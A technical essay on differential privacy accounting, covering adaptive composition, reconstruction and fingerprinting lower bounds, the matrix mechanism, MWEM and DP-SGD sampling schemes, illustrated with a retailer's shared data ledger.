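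The advanced theorem limits the loss only for a fixed sequence of queries. The running loss goes up and down at random, and a rival who knows every other record can calculate it from the answers. Such a rival can keep querying until the loss is unusually high, then stop.

Rogers and colleagues define two tools for tracking privacy loss. A privacy filter has a fixed budget, which it uses to determine before each query whether to answer or halt. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and instead gives a running upper limit on the loss so far. With high probability, all of the odometer's limits hold at once. Because they must hold at every possible stopping point, an odometer's limit must sometimes be slightly looser than a filter's.

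The filters of 2016 had the right square-root growth, but their constants were too large for practical use. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed that penalty. For queries with δ = 0, their filter halts before the next query would push

√(2 ln(1/δ) · sum of ε²) + ½ · sum of ε²

above the total ε. This matches advanced composition, constants included, even when the analyst picks each ε after seeing the earlier answers.

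EDH-IIoT needs a filter because nobody knows in advance who will ask or at what ε. Once its budget check is corrected, subtracting each query's ε from the budget is a valid filter, but it uses up the budget faster than necessary. For 155 queries with ε values spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.12, the range in EDH-IIoT's test, simple addition gives a total privacy loss of about 10, while Whitehouse and colleagues' filter gives about 5.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

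Regehr and colleagues show that the most exact accountant does not always make the best filter. Under simple addition, Rényi accounting and Gaussian accounting, the analyst can choose the ε, ρ or μ of each query as they go without weakening the privacy guarantee. With exact loss distributions, an analyst who does this can sometimes exceed the budget. One query may rarely reveal a lot while another often reveals a little, and choosing between them according to earlier answers can reveal more than any fixed sequence would. The true ε and δ are then larger than intended, but only by a factor that grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

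A ledger that uses Gaussian noise for every answer avoids the problem altogether, because Gaussian accounting is both exact and safe for adaptive budgets.

### Separate records and colluding requesters

Under parallel composition, when queries use different records, such as one on Bob's purchases and one on Claire's, the total ε is the largest of their individual ε values rather than their sum. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) proves a version of this rule that still holds when later queries depend on earlier answers.

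The rule greatly reduces the error in the test with five invented customers. If 150 queries are spread evenly over them, each purchase counts in only 30 answers. At a total ε of 1, simple addition gives an average error of 3,000, and exact Gaussian accounting at δ = 10⁻⁶ gives about 1,850. Even the smaller error is 37% of a customer's total, far above the roughly 2% from reusing stored answers.

The groups must stay separate when one unit of data changes. If the unit is a purchase, grouping by customer name meets this condition. Grouping customers into "the ten biggest customers" and "everyone else" does not, because one extra purchase can move a customer, with their whole history, from one group to the other. If the unit is a supplier, groups based on customer name also overlap, because one supplier's data can affect the totals of every customer who buys its products.

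Requesters, unlike customers, can't be treated as separate. Two distributors who ask about the same purchases can compare answers, and one competitor could ask through two subsidiaries. In Steinke's view, the greatest risk to privacy is that an attacker combines information from several releases. If each requester has a budget of 1, the privacy loss from their combined answers can therefore exceed 1.

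Suppose five distributors each receive 150 answers with fresh Gaussian noise, and each set of answers satisfies ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If the five pool their answers, simple addition gives ε = 5 at δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. Exact Gaussian accounting gives about 2.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, still well above 1. To keep the total at ε = 1 no matter which distributors collude, the retailer has to make all five share one privacy budget. With separate noise for each distributor, the average error then rises from 4,130 to about 9,200. If all five want the same totals, the retailer can give them the same noisy answers, which keeps the total at ε = 1 and the average error at 4,130.

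Queries that arrive at the same time don't need a separate privacy allowance. Regehr and colleagues report that, for all common forms of differential privacy, interleaving queries from several parties causes no more privacy loss than running the same queries one after another. The software still has to record every query.

### Which number to report

Privacy accounting usually ends by converting the result to a single ε at some small δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conversion discards too much information and that practitioners should report μ instead.

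The main example is an image classifier trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker accepts false alarms on 10% of the records that were not in the training data, the full analysis shows that they can detect at most 61% of the records that were. The bound from ε and δ alone is 99.95%.

Values of ε are also hard to compare when their δs differ. Gomez and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their μ values, 1.26 and 1.31, rank the two correctly, since a lower μ means more privacy.

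The ε, δ pair also overstates the risk for the 150 ledger answers. Their exact μ is about 0.24, so a rival who starts from even odds can be right at most 54.7% of the time, while the limit from ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ alone is 73.1%. If the retailer accepted the 73.1% limit, it could raise μ to 1.23, and the average error would fall from 4,130 to about 790, which is 16% of the customer's total.

That would be a real loss of privacy, though, with the ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ rising from 1 to about 6.2. A rival who accepted only 1% false alarms could detect a purchase up to 13.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% under a guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 0. Testing at even odds is therefore a poor way to measure protection against an attacker who acts only when nearly certain.

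μ does not suit every mechanism. Gomez and colleagues find that it fits DP-SGD very closely when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps. It fits a single coin-toss answer poorly, and if all anyone knows about a mechanism is one ε and one δ above zero, there may be no valid μ at all.

Terada and colleagues object that μ is not on the scale people already use. They propose reporting the ε that would give the same protection at a stated false-alarm rate. On their measure, the 2020 US Census redistricting data has an ε of about 4.25 at a 1% false-alarm rate and 2.94 at 5%, whereas the published figure, ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, sounds like almost no protection. The 150 ledger answers would have an ε of about 0.6 at a 1% rate.

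Dropping ε entirely would probably meet resistance. One expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) called it "a Rosetta Stone" across the different kinds of differential privacy. Members of a shared ledger don't have to agree on one measure. If the ledger records the type of noise, its scale and the sensitivity for every answer, any member can calculate the figure they prefer, and recalculate it when a better privacy accounting method appears.

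## Proofs about how many accurate answers are possible

Exact accounting still left an 82% error in the 150 running totals. Better accounting can't reduce that error, but a different way of adding noise can. How much it can help depends on limits that apply to every possible method.

### Rebuilding records from noisy counts

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved the earliest of these limits in 2003, before differential privacy existed. They showed that anyone who gets enough counts, each accurate enough, can rebuild almost the whole dataset. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two attacks behind the proof.

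Suppose a rival knows everything about four deliveries, A, B, C and D, except which ones were late. That leaves 16 possibilities. The retailer adds noise to every count, but the error is always less than 1. The rival asks how many of A and C were late and gets 2.3. The true count must be above 1.3 and can't exceed 2, so both were late, and four possibilities remain. For B and C the answer is 0.4, so the true count is 0 or 1. C was late, so B was on time. For A and D the answer is 0.8, and by the same reasoning D was on time. The rival now knows which of the four deliveries were late, from three noisy answers that each covered two deliveries.

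The rival was lucky to get 2.3, but a rival who can make enough queries doesn't need luck. Suppose a rival asks how many deliveries were late in every possible subset of 100, and each answer is within 5 of the true count. The rival then picks any list of late deliveries whose counts are within 5 of all the answers. If that list left out 11 deliveries that really were late, it would imply a count of 0 for the query covering exactly those 11. The true count is 11, so the published answer is at least 6, and the list doesn't fit. A list that fits can therefore leave out at most 10 late deliveries and, by the same argument, wrongly include at most 10, so it is right about at least 80 of the 100 deliveries.

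That attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ queries, which nobody can ask. Dinur and Nissim's practical attack needs queries on only about as many random subsets as there are records, and a computer can quickly find a list that fits the answers using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. However, this attack requires more accurate answers. If every answer is within E of the truth, the attacker gets at most E² records wrong, up to a constant factor, so the attack works when the error is well below the square root of the number of records. For a ledger of 10,000 deliveries, that means well below 100. With errors of at most 10, the rival would get something like 100 deliveries wrong, or 1%.

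Differential privacy doesn't need much more noise than this limit requires. Adding separate Gaussian noise to each of 10,000 such counts, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, gives an average error of about 340.

The attack also works on quantities such as order sizes, and it still works if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong. The rival doesn't have to name individual deliveries, because counts for combinations of a few attributes, such as product, depot and carrier, can be enough. Noise above the square root of the number of records stops the attack but doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that answers every query from a random half of the records, which could expose that half completely even though nobody could rebuild the rest.

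The square-root limit does not apply to some types of query, such as the threshold query, which counts the records up to a given value. A running total is a threshold query on the date, so there is room to improve on the 82%.

### How many records accurate answers need

A stronger limit comes from fingerprinting codes, a method for catching pirates. A film studio can hide a different code in each preview copy so that it can trace a leak. Several pirates might mix their copies to blur the code, but wherever all their codes have the same bit, the mixed copy has that bit too. Fingerprinting codes are designed so that this is enough to identify at least one of the pirates.

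*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) applies these codes to query systems. Each record is one pirate's code, written as a row of yes/no attributes, and a user asks for the fraction of records with a "yes" for each attribute. If every record has a "yes" for a given attribute, an answer with an error below one third still rounds to "yes". The rounded answers therefore behave like a mixed copy, and the tracing method identifies a record that is in the data. A differentially private system can't allow this identification, so its answers can't be that accurate.

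The best codes for n pirates are about n² bits long, so a private system needs at least about √d records to estimate d attributes, even if its estimates may be off by a third. Without privacy, a sample of about log d records is enough.

For large sets of queries, Bun and colleagues prove that the number of records must be at least about

√d × log(number of queries) / (α² × ε),

where α is the largest error allowed, as a fraction of all records. Halving the error takes four times as many records, and halving ε takes twice as many. The formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, so it gives only a sense of scale. For a ledger with 40 yes/no attributes, a billion queries, an error of 1% and ε = 1, it gives 1.3 million records. A billion queries is not far-fetched, since there are over two billion ways to fix the values of seven attributes out of 40. Without privacy, about 210,000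 records would do. With separate noise on each answer, the retailer would need about 3.2 million.

This limit applies to the hardest sets of queries. Many useful sets are easier.

### Measuring a few totals and deriving the rest

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2017) give a small example of an easier set in *Differentially Private Query Learning*. A table lists how many students fall into each of four grade bands, and an analyst wants the totals for all ten possible ranges of bands. One student can count in up to six of the ten totals, so adding Laplace noise to each total separately requires a scale of 6/ε. The school could instead add noise only to the four band counts. Each student counts in one band, so the scale is 1/ε, and the school can add up the noisy counts to get any range. Even the widest range, which sums all four noisy counts, has an average error of 2.2/ε.

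*Optimizing Linear Counting Queries Under Differential Privacy* (Li, Hay and colleagues, 2009) generalizes this idea into the matrix mechanism. The mechanism adds noise to the answers to a well-chosen set of "strategy" queries, then derives all the requested answers from these noisy results.

For the 150 running totals, an obvious strategy is to measure each day's new purchases and add up the measurements. The first day's figure includes everything bought earlier. Each purchase then counts in one measurement instead of up to 150, so Laplace noise of scale 100 satisfies ε = 1 for the whole series. The noise in the totals grows slowly over the days because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

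Nikolov, Tang and Ullman (2026), in *Online Matrix Factorization, Online Private Query Release, and Online Discrepancy Minimization*, describe how to find better strategies. Write the queries as a matrix Q, with one row per query and one column per kind of record, and split it into a product Q = LR. The rows of R are the measurements, and L holds the instructions for combining them. Call the square root of a row's or column's sum of squares its length. With Gaussian noise, the largest standard deviation is proportional to

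(longest column of R) × (longest row of L).

The smallest possible value of this product is γ₂(Q), which measures how hard the queries are. Adding separate noise to each of 150 running totals gives a product of √150, or about 12.2. A good factorization reduces it to about 2.7. The table gives the errors, calculated from the formulas at a total ε of 1.

| Method | Average error over the 150 days | Error on the last day | Last day's error in a total of 5,050 |
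|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Gaussian noise on each total | 4,130 | 4,130 | 82% |
| Laplace noise on each day's purchases | 930 | 1,380 | 27% |
| Good factorization, Gaussian noise | 840 | 900 | 18% |

The Gaussian rows use δ = 10⁻⁶, while the simple daily method has δ = 0 and needs no matrix calculations. Even so, an 18% error is large.

Edmonds, Nikolov and Ullman proved in 2020 that on a large enough dataset, no private method can beat the best factorization by more than a logarithmic factor. Finding the best factorization can be hard because the general algorithm has to handle every possible kind of record. *Weighted Fourier Factorizations* (Lebeda, Nikolov and Tang, 2025) avoids this problem for marginal tables, which count the records for every combination of a few attributes, such as late deliveries by depot and carrier. Its method finds the exact optimum in time that depends on the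 number of records and the size of the requested tables.

### Building a synthetic dataset step by step

The matrix mechanism chooses its measurements by looking only at the queries. Hardt, Ligett and McSherry (2012), in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release*, look at the data as well. Their algorithm, MWEM, builds a synthetic dataset, meaning invented records with roughly the same statistics as the real ones. It starts by assuming that every kind of record is equally common, then repeats three steps:

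1. Choose a query that the synthetic data answer badly. The choice is random, but the probability rises steeply with the size of the error.
2. Measure that query on the real data, with Laplace noise.
3. Adjust the synthetic data. If their answer was too low, multiply the weight of every kind of record that counts towards the query by a factor above 1. If it was too high, use a factor below 1. Then rescale the weights to the right total.

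Take 1,000 deliveries, each to the north or the south and either late or on time, and three queries: how many were late, how many went north, and how many did both. MWEM treats the number of records as public. With ε = 1 and three rounds, the algorithm uses the real data six times, so each use gets an ε of 1/6 and the Laplace noise has scale 6. In the practical variant, the third step repeats until the synthetic data match every measurement so far. A run might go like this:

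| | North, late | North, on time | South, late | South, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Start | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| After measuring "late" as 405 | 202.5 | 297.5 | 202.5 | 297.5 |
| After measuring "north and late" as 293 | 293 | 297.5 | 112 | 297.5 |
| After measuring "north" as 504 | 293 | 211 | 112 | 384 |

At the start, the synthetic data contain 500 late deliveries, but the true number is 400. This is the largest of the three errors, and the algorithm picks that query with a probability of about 98%. By the end, every cell is within 16 of its true value.

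MWEM isn't worth the effort for three queries, because measuring them directly would need noise of scale 3 instead of 6. It helps when there are thousands of queries, because its noise depends on the number of rounds and not on the number of queries. Hardt and colleagues found large improvements on several small statistical datasets. But when they wanted only two-attribute tables from a larger health survey, an older method that measured everything was competitive at ε of 0.1 or more.

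The retailer can also apply the idea to queries as they arrive. In *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis* (Hardt and Rothblum, 2010), the system keeps a public synthetic dataset and privately checks whether it answers each new query well enough. If it does, the requester gets the synthetic answer, which uses almost none of the privacy budget. If not, the system releases a fresh noisy answer and adjusts the synthetic data. The number of adjustments is at most about the number of records, however many queries arrive. This system can answer new queries from what it has already released, whereas EDH-IIoT's ledger can reuse an answer only when the same query is repeated.

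### When multiplicative weights beat separate noise

*PREM* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) collects the best proven error bounds. The table shows how the largest error in a count grows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Growth of the error |
|---|---|
| Noise on each answer, δ = 0 | queries / ε |
| Noise on each answer, δ above 0 | √queries / ε |
| Noise on the count of every kind of record | √(kinds of record) / ε |
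| Multiplicative weights, δ = 0 | records^(2/3) / ε^(1/3) |
| Multiplicative weights, δ above 0 | √records / √ε |

The second and last rows show that multiplicative weights help only when there are more queries than records, and the missing logarithms raise that threshold further. For a million records of about a million possible kinds, 100,000 queries and ε = 1, the guarantee that Hardt and colleagues prove for MWEM, at the best number of rounds, allows an error of 350,000, or 35% of the records. With separate Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁶, even the worst of the 100,000 answers would typically be off by only about 6,000, or 0.6%. MWEM usually does much better than its guarantee, since the proof covers the worst possible data, but a retailer with a few thousand planned queries has little reason to try it first.

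PREM's answers are within a chosen percentage of the truth, plus an additional error that grows only logarithmically. For now, this is useful only for very large datasets. In the same example, with a 10% relative error allowed, the logarithmic factors multiply to about 1.1 million, which is more than the number of records. PREM therefore doesn't yet help small depots, where a relative error would be useful because fixed noise is large compared with the count.

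### The computing cost

The multiplicative weights method stores a weight for every possible kind of record. A ledger with 1,000 products, 50 depots, 5,000 customers, 52 weeks and a late or on-time mark has 26 billion possible kinds of record, and basic MWEM goes through all of them for every query in every round.

*Fast-MWEM* (Haris, Choi and Laksanawisit, 2026) makes the work per round grow with the square root of the number of queries instead of the number itself. For 100,000 queries, that is roughly 316 times less work. However, its theorem adds 1 divided by the number of queries to δ, to cover the chance that the search index misses a query. With 100,000 queries this adds 10⁻⁵, which is too much for a ledger of a million records unless the index is made more reliable. The work also still grows with the number of kinds of record.

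No algorithm can remove that obstacle in general if standard cryptography is secure. As *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) recounts, Ullman and Vadhan proved in 2011 that, under that assumption, generating private synthetic data can take time exponential in the number of attributes, even if the data only need to be accurate for two-attribute tables. The proof relies on specially constructed data, and real data are often easier. Hardt and colleagues handled a real dataset with 2⁷⁷ possible kinds of record by storing the weights as a product of smaller tables.

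Later programs follow the same pattern of selecting queries, measuring them and reconstructing a dataset. One of them, MST, won a NIST synthetic-data challenge. The finished dataset can answer any number of further queries without further privacy loss, but nothing guarantees that those answers are accurate. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that synthetic data tailored to one list of queries may give inaccurate answers to others, and suggests planning for a broad list, such as all three-attribute tables.

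### Planned and unplanned queries

Nikolov and colleagues proved that a factorization doesn't require the full list of queries in advance. Their system adds measurements as new queries arrive and reuses earlier ones, and its error stays within logarithmic factors of the error of the best factorization for the whole list. The accuracy guarantee can fail if the analyst chooses queries after seeing earlier answers, because a later query can be built so that the old noise adds up instead of cancelling.

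In November, Nikolov and Tang removed that restriction in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026). They had expected to prove that such analysts must face much larger errors, but OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proposed an algorithm that refuted their conjecture. They developed the algorithm into the new method with the model's help. They also proved that some penalty for not knowing the queries in advance is unavoidable, although it may be as small as roughly the square root of log N, where N is the number of possible kinds of record.

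In theory, planning gains only logarithmic factors over the best system that answers queries as they arrive, but those factors matter in practice. The 2026 guarantees include the cube of log N, which is about 2,600 for a million kinds of record, whereas the whole gain from factorization for the 150 running totals was less than fivefold. The actual errors may be far below the guarantees, but neither paper tests its method on data.

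Planning for queries in advance allows much smaller errors than adding fresh noise to every answer, which is how the simulated ledgers handle new queries. A retailer who knows that distributors will want running totals can publish one noisy figure a day. A customer total then needs to be only about 28,000 items, instead of 83,000, for the last day's error to be within 5%. The series can also continue for years at ε = 1 if the unit of privacy is a purchase, since each day's figure covers only new purchases, but the daily privacy losses add up if the unit is a customer.

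The retailer still has to decide how finely to divide the figures. It can't use daily totals to answer a question about red items. It could if it published a separate figure for each of the seven colours, and this wouldn't weaken privacy, because each purchase would still count toward only one figure. But a total over all colours would then contain seven times as many noise terms, and its error would be about 2.6 times as large.

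## Private training as a series of noisy queries

The third firm, which wants a forecasting model, can't give the retailer a list of queries in advance. But its training program gets information from the records only through thousands of sums, and it can add noise to each one.

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program measures how wrong the model is on known examples, as a single number called the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little against its gradient value, so that the loss falls, and repeats. Going through all the data for every move would be slow, so most programs estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples.

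### The steps of DP-SGD

Martín Abadi and six colleagues introduced DP-SGD in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Each step works like this:

1. Choose a batch at random. In the version that most proofs cover, each example joins the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If it is longer, multiply it by C divided by its length. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
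4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. Here σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the intended batch size to get an average.
7. Move the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

Steps 3 to 5 do what the ledger does when it caps large orders, adds them up and adds noise, but each answer is much larger. For a model with a million parameters, each query returns a million numbers, and one example can change all of them. Clipping limits the combined length of those changes to C, so the sensitivity is C however many parameters the model has. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing an example instead of removing it, the sensitivity is 2C and the noise has to double.

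*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a series of "adaptive batch linear queries". Each query depends on the earlier answers, because the gradients depend on the current parameters. Everything after step 5 only processes a noisy answer, so the guarantee covers every intermediate model as well as the finished one.

### Why thousands of steps are affordable

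Suppose a program runs 1,000 steps with σ = 1 and uses every example in every step. Each step has μ = 1, so the total μ is √1,000, or about 32. That corresponds to an ε above 600 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

If each batch contains 1% of the examples, a given example takes part in only about ten steps. For an attacker who knew which ten, the total μ would be √10, or an ε of about 18. The rest of the reduction comes from the attacker not knowing which steps used the example, since each step had a 99% chance of not including it.

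The effect on a single step takes one line to prove. Let Q be the probability of some output without the example, and suppose that including the example multiplies this by at most e^ε. If the program includes the example with probability q, the output's probability is at most

(1 − q)Q + q·e^ε·Q = (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·Q.

The step's ε therefore falls to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which is about 0.017 when ε = 1 and the sampling rate q is 1%. This effect, called amplification by sampling, occurs only if the sampling is random and secret. A program gets no amplification if it reads the ledger in the order it was written, or if all the ledger's members share its random seed.

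Over many steps with Gaussian noise, the total loss behaves roughly like that of a single Gaussian answer with

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where T is the number of steps. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe an accountant based on this kind of approximation. The loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does for ledger queries, but it starts from a much smaller amount per step.

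The formula also shows that sampling can't make up for adding very little noise at a step. As σ falls, the term e^(1/σ²) − 1 grows from 1.7 at σ = 1 to about 54 at σ = 0.5 and about 900,000 at σ = 0.27.

### An example with 100,000 machine records

Suppose a manufacturer trains a model with a million parameters to predict breakdowns from 100,000 machine records. It makes ten passes through the data in batches of 1,000 records, with σ = 1. This takes 1,000 steps with q = 1%.

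In each step, the program adds noise with standard deviation C to each of a million numbers. As a vector, that noise has a length of about C × √1,000,000, or 1,000C. Dividing by the batch size of 1,000 leaves noise of length about C in the averaged gradient. This is about as long as the true average can ever be, and the true average reaches that length only if all 1,000 gradients point the same way.

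Training can still make progress because the noise is spread over a million directions, so its component along the true gradient is typically only 0.001C. The noise also partly cancels from step to step, while a consistent signal adds up.

The table compares this setup with larger batches, using the approximation above and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Batch size | σ | Steps in ten passes | Length of noise in the averaged gradient | μ | ε |
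|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | C | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.1C | 1.31 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.25C | 0.42 | 1.6 |

Batches of 10,000 cut the noise tenfold, but ε rises to about 6 because each step is ten times as likely to include a given record. Raising σ to 2.5 brings ε back to 1.6, and the noise is still only a quarter of what it was with small batches. But the model gets 100 updates instead of 1,000 for the same number of gradient calculations.

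At μ = 0.41, a rival who starts from even odds can be right about a record at most 58% of the time. But a δ of 10⁻⁵ is 1 divided by the number of records, and the usual advice is to set it lower. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ε would be about 1.8.

These are approximations, and they probably understate ε slightly. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) lists numerically exact values for independent sampling. With 1,000 steps, q = 1% and σ = 1.22, the exact ε is 1.26, while the approximation gives 1.17. With 781 steps, q = 1.3% and σ = 0.855, the exact ε is 3, while the approximation gives about 2.5. The exact ε for the manufacturer's first setup is therefore likely closer to 1.9 than to 1.6.

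### Independent sampling in the proofs, shuffling in the software

All these figures assume that each record joins each batch independently, a scheme called Poisson subsampling. Most training software instead shuffles the records once per pass and cuts the list into equal batches. Fetching random records is slow when a dataset doesn't fit in memory, and varying batch sizes are awkward for systems designed for fixed ones.

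The mismatch dates back to the paper that introduced the method, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, which describes shuffling as the practical choice but assumes independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later teams have also shuffled their data and reported the ε for independent sampling, a habit that *DP-λCGD* (2026) calls "common but undesirable".

Chua and colleagues showed that the difference between independent sampling and shuffling can be large. For a single pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Using the records in a fixed, known order gives 10.997, so shuffling added almost no protection. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with independent sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

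Shuffling leaks more because its batches are all the same size, so whether one record is in a batch depends on which others are. Suppose an attacker knows that every record but one lowers a certain number in the sum by 1. In batches of 1,000, a batch without the remaining record totals −1,000 before noise, so a batch with a higher total must contain it. With independent sampling, knowing the other records in a batch doesn't help the attacker tell whether that one is there.

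*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap doesn't go away with more passes through the data. It also presents a way to do independent sampling on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training, already offers independent sampling, and Google's TensorFlow Privacy includes a reminder that its figures are based on independent sampling.

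Nobody yet has a method for computing the exact ε of shuffled training. Shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, so if the manufacturer's software shuffles, the manufacturer can claim ε ≈ 18 for its first setup. The true figure may be much lower, but the manufacturer can't claim 1.6.

### How little noise a shuffled pass can use

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, approach the problem from the other side and ask how small σ can be before privacy fails. Define the attacker's advantage as 1 − FP − FN, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. They prove that for one shuffled pass of M steps, either

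σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the best attacker's advantage is at least

½ × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

| Steps in the pass | Smallest σ that escapes the bound | Advantage if σ is lower | Right from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | at least 0.45 | at least 72% |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | at least 0.46 | at least 73% |

A hundred times as many steps barely lowers the threshold, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

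In the proof, an attacker subtracts what the other records contributed and rescales the rest. This leaves M random numbers with standard deviation 1, one of which is higher by 1/σ if the record was present. Without that increase, the largest of 1,000 such numbers is usually below √(2 ln 1,000), or 3.7. When 1/σ is above that, the attacker can test for the record by checking whether any number exceeds 1/σ. The record's own number does so half the time, while noise alone causes a false alarm at most 11% of the time.

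The same threshold applies to independent sampling, but the guaranteed advantage is about 37% smaller because a record has a 37% chance of not appearing in any batch during the pass.

The threshold is low in practice. The manufacturer's σ of 1 is well above it, and so are the noise levels in the published training setups that Dong and Özgür compare, where the lowest σ for independent sampling is 0.56. But exceeding the threshold isn't enough for good privacy. For a standard set of 50,000 images in batches of 128, Ertan and van Dijk find that noise exactly at the threshold gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass through the data.

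They also argue that even this much noise ruins accuracy. When they tested this on those images, accuracy after ten passes fell from 80.1% to 40.4%. However, they chose the learning settings for training without noise and kept the same settings when they added noise. With batches of 512, accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 59.8%. The test is therefore weak evidence about what well-tuned private training can achieve.

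One can object that the attacker in the proof is unrealistically strong. This attacker sees every noisy update and knows what all the other records contributed, while a customer who receives only the manufacturer's finished model sees far less. Ertan and van Dijk accept much of this objection and suggest reading their result as a limit of the attacker model more than of DP-SGD.

But the standard proofs of ε assume the same attacker, so a company that quotes their ε as its guarantee can't dismiss that attacker as unrealistic when the result is unfavorable. Some attackers also see the updates in practice. In federated learning, where several companies train a model together without pooling their records, each participant sends its updates to a central server.

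### Sampling schemes that software can follow

Several papers from 2026 try to close the gap with schemes that are easier to run than independent sampling and easier to analyse than shuffling. The leading candidate is random allocation, also called balanced iteration subsampling. The program separately assigns each record to exactly k of the T steps, chosen at random. Batch sizes still vary a little, but software can cap them.

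van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, show how quickly privacy improves above the threshold. With one appearance per pass and enough steps, the attacker's advantage is close to

√((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(M − 1)) / √(2π).

For 1,000 steps and σ = 1, that is 0.017, compared with at least 0.45 when σ is below 0.27. Their proven guarantee is much weaker than this numerical result. Their theorem requires about 1.14 million steps to guarantee an advantage of at most 0.01 at σ = 1, whereas the formula above reaches 0.01 at about 2,700 steps.

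Random allocation can even be more private than independent sampling. In the manufacturer's first setup, independent sampling uses each record in ten steps on average, but about three records in every thousand appear in 20 or more. Each extra appearance leaks more about a record, and the privacy guarantee has to cover these records too. Random allocation avoids this problem by using every record in exactly ten steps. Dong and Özgür prove that random allocation is the best scheme at very low and very high noise, among schemes that assign each record separately.

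Random allocation needed modestly less noise than independent sampling, up to 9.6% less across more than 60 training setups, mostly where σ was small. For the manufacturer's sampling pattern at ε = 1.26, σ falls from 1.22 to 1.18. The choice of accountant matters far more, because under an earlier Rényi analysis random allocation needs σ = 2.09 for the same guarantee. Dong and Özgür got the 1.18 figure by simulating the attacker's observations many times, which took between 12 minutes and 12 hours per setup on ordinary processors.

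*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) reports that a faster calculation, by Feldman and Shenfeld, matches simulated values almost exactly. But in Dong and Özgür's comparison, it sometimes required up to 20.5% more noise than independent sampling when each record took part many times.

Existing accountants assume independent sampling, but it would be simpler to keep using them. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) works out when that is safe for random allocation. A Rényi accountant's limits on the effect of removing a record remain valid at whole-number values of λ from 2 upwards. The more exact accountants, which store the full distribution of the privacy loss, can underestimate the loss. Switching to random allocation therefore means checking the accountant as well.

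*Counting on Dummies* (October 2026) analyses batches capped at a maximum size, and attackers who can see how many records each batch contains.

### Dividing by the batch size

Even with the right sampling, step 6 can break the guarantee. Most proofs stop at the noisy sum in step 5 and treat the division as later processing, which is correct if the divisor is a public constant. But some programs divide by the actual number of examples in the batch, or by q times the number of records in the dataset. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that both of these divisors depend on the data.

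Adding a record can change the divisor, which changes the size of the noise in every parameter. An attacker can look for that change even if the record's own gradient is zero. The more parameters there are, the more precisely the attacker can measure the size of the noise. The standard analysis misses this because it doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested single training steps from four published methods and found that all four leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed. The test datasets had only four or five records, where one record makes the greatest difference, because thorough tests on large datasets would take too much computing. For 60,000 images, they calculated the guarantees instead. These were still noticeably weaker than claimed for the three methods that divide by q times the number of records, but close to the claim for the method that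 divides by the actual batch size.

The following estimate, which is not in the paper, uses the manufacturer's first setup. If the program divides by q times the number of records, removing one of 100,000 records changes the noise by only 0.001%. With a million parameters, that change adds a μ of about 0.014 per step, or 0.45 over 1,000 steps, slightly more than the 0.41 from the gradients. The combined μ is 0.61, which raises ε from about 1.6 to about 2.5.

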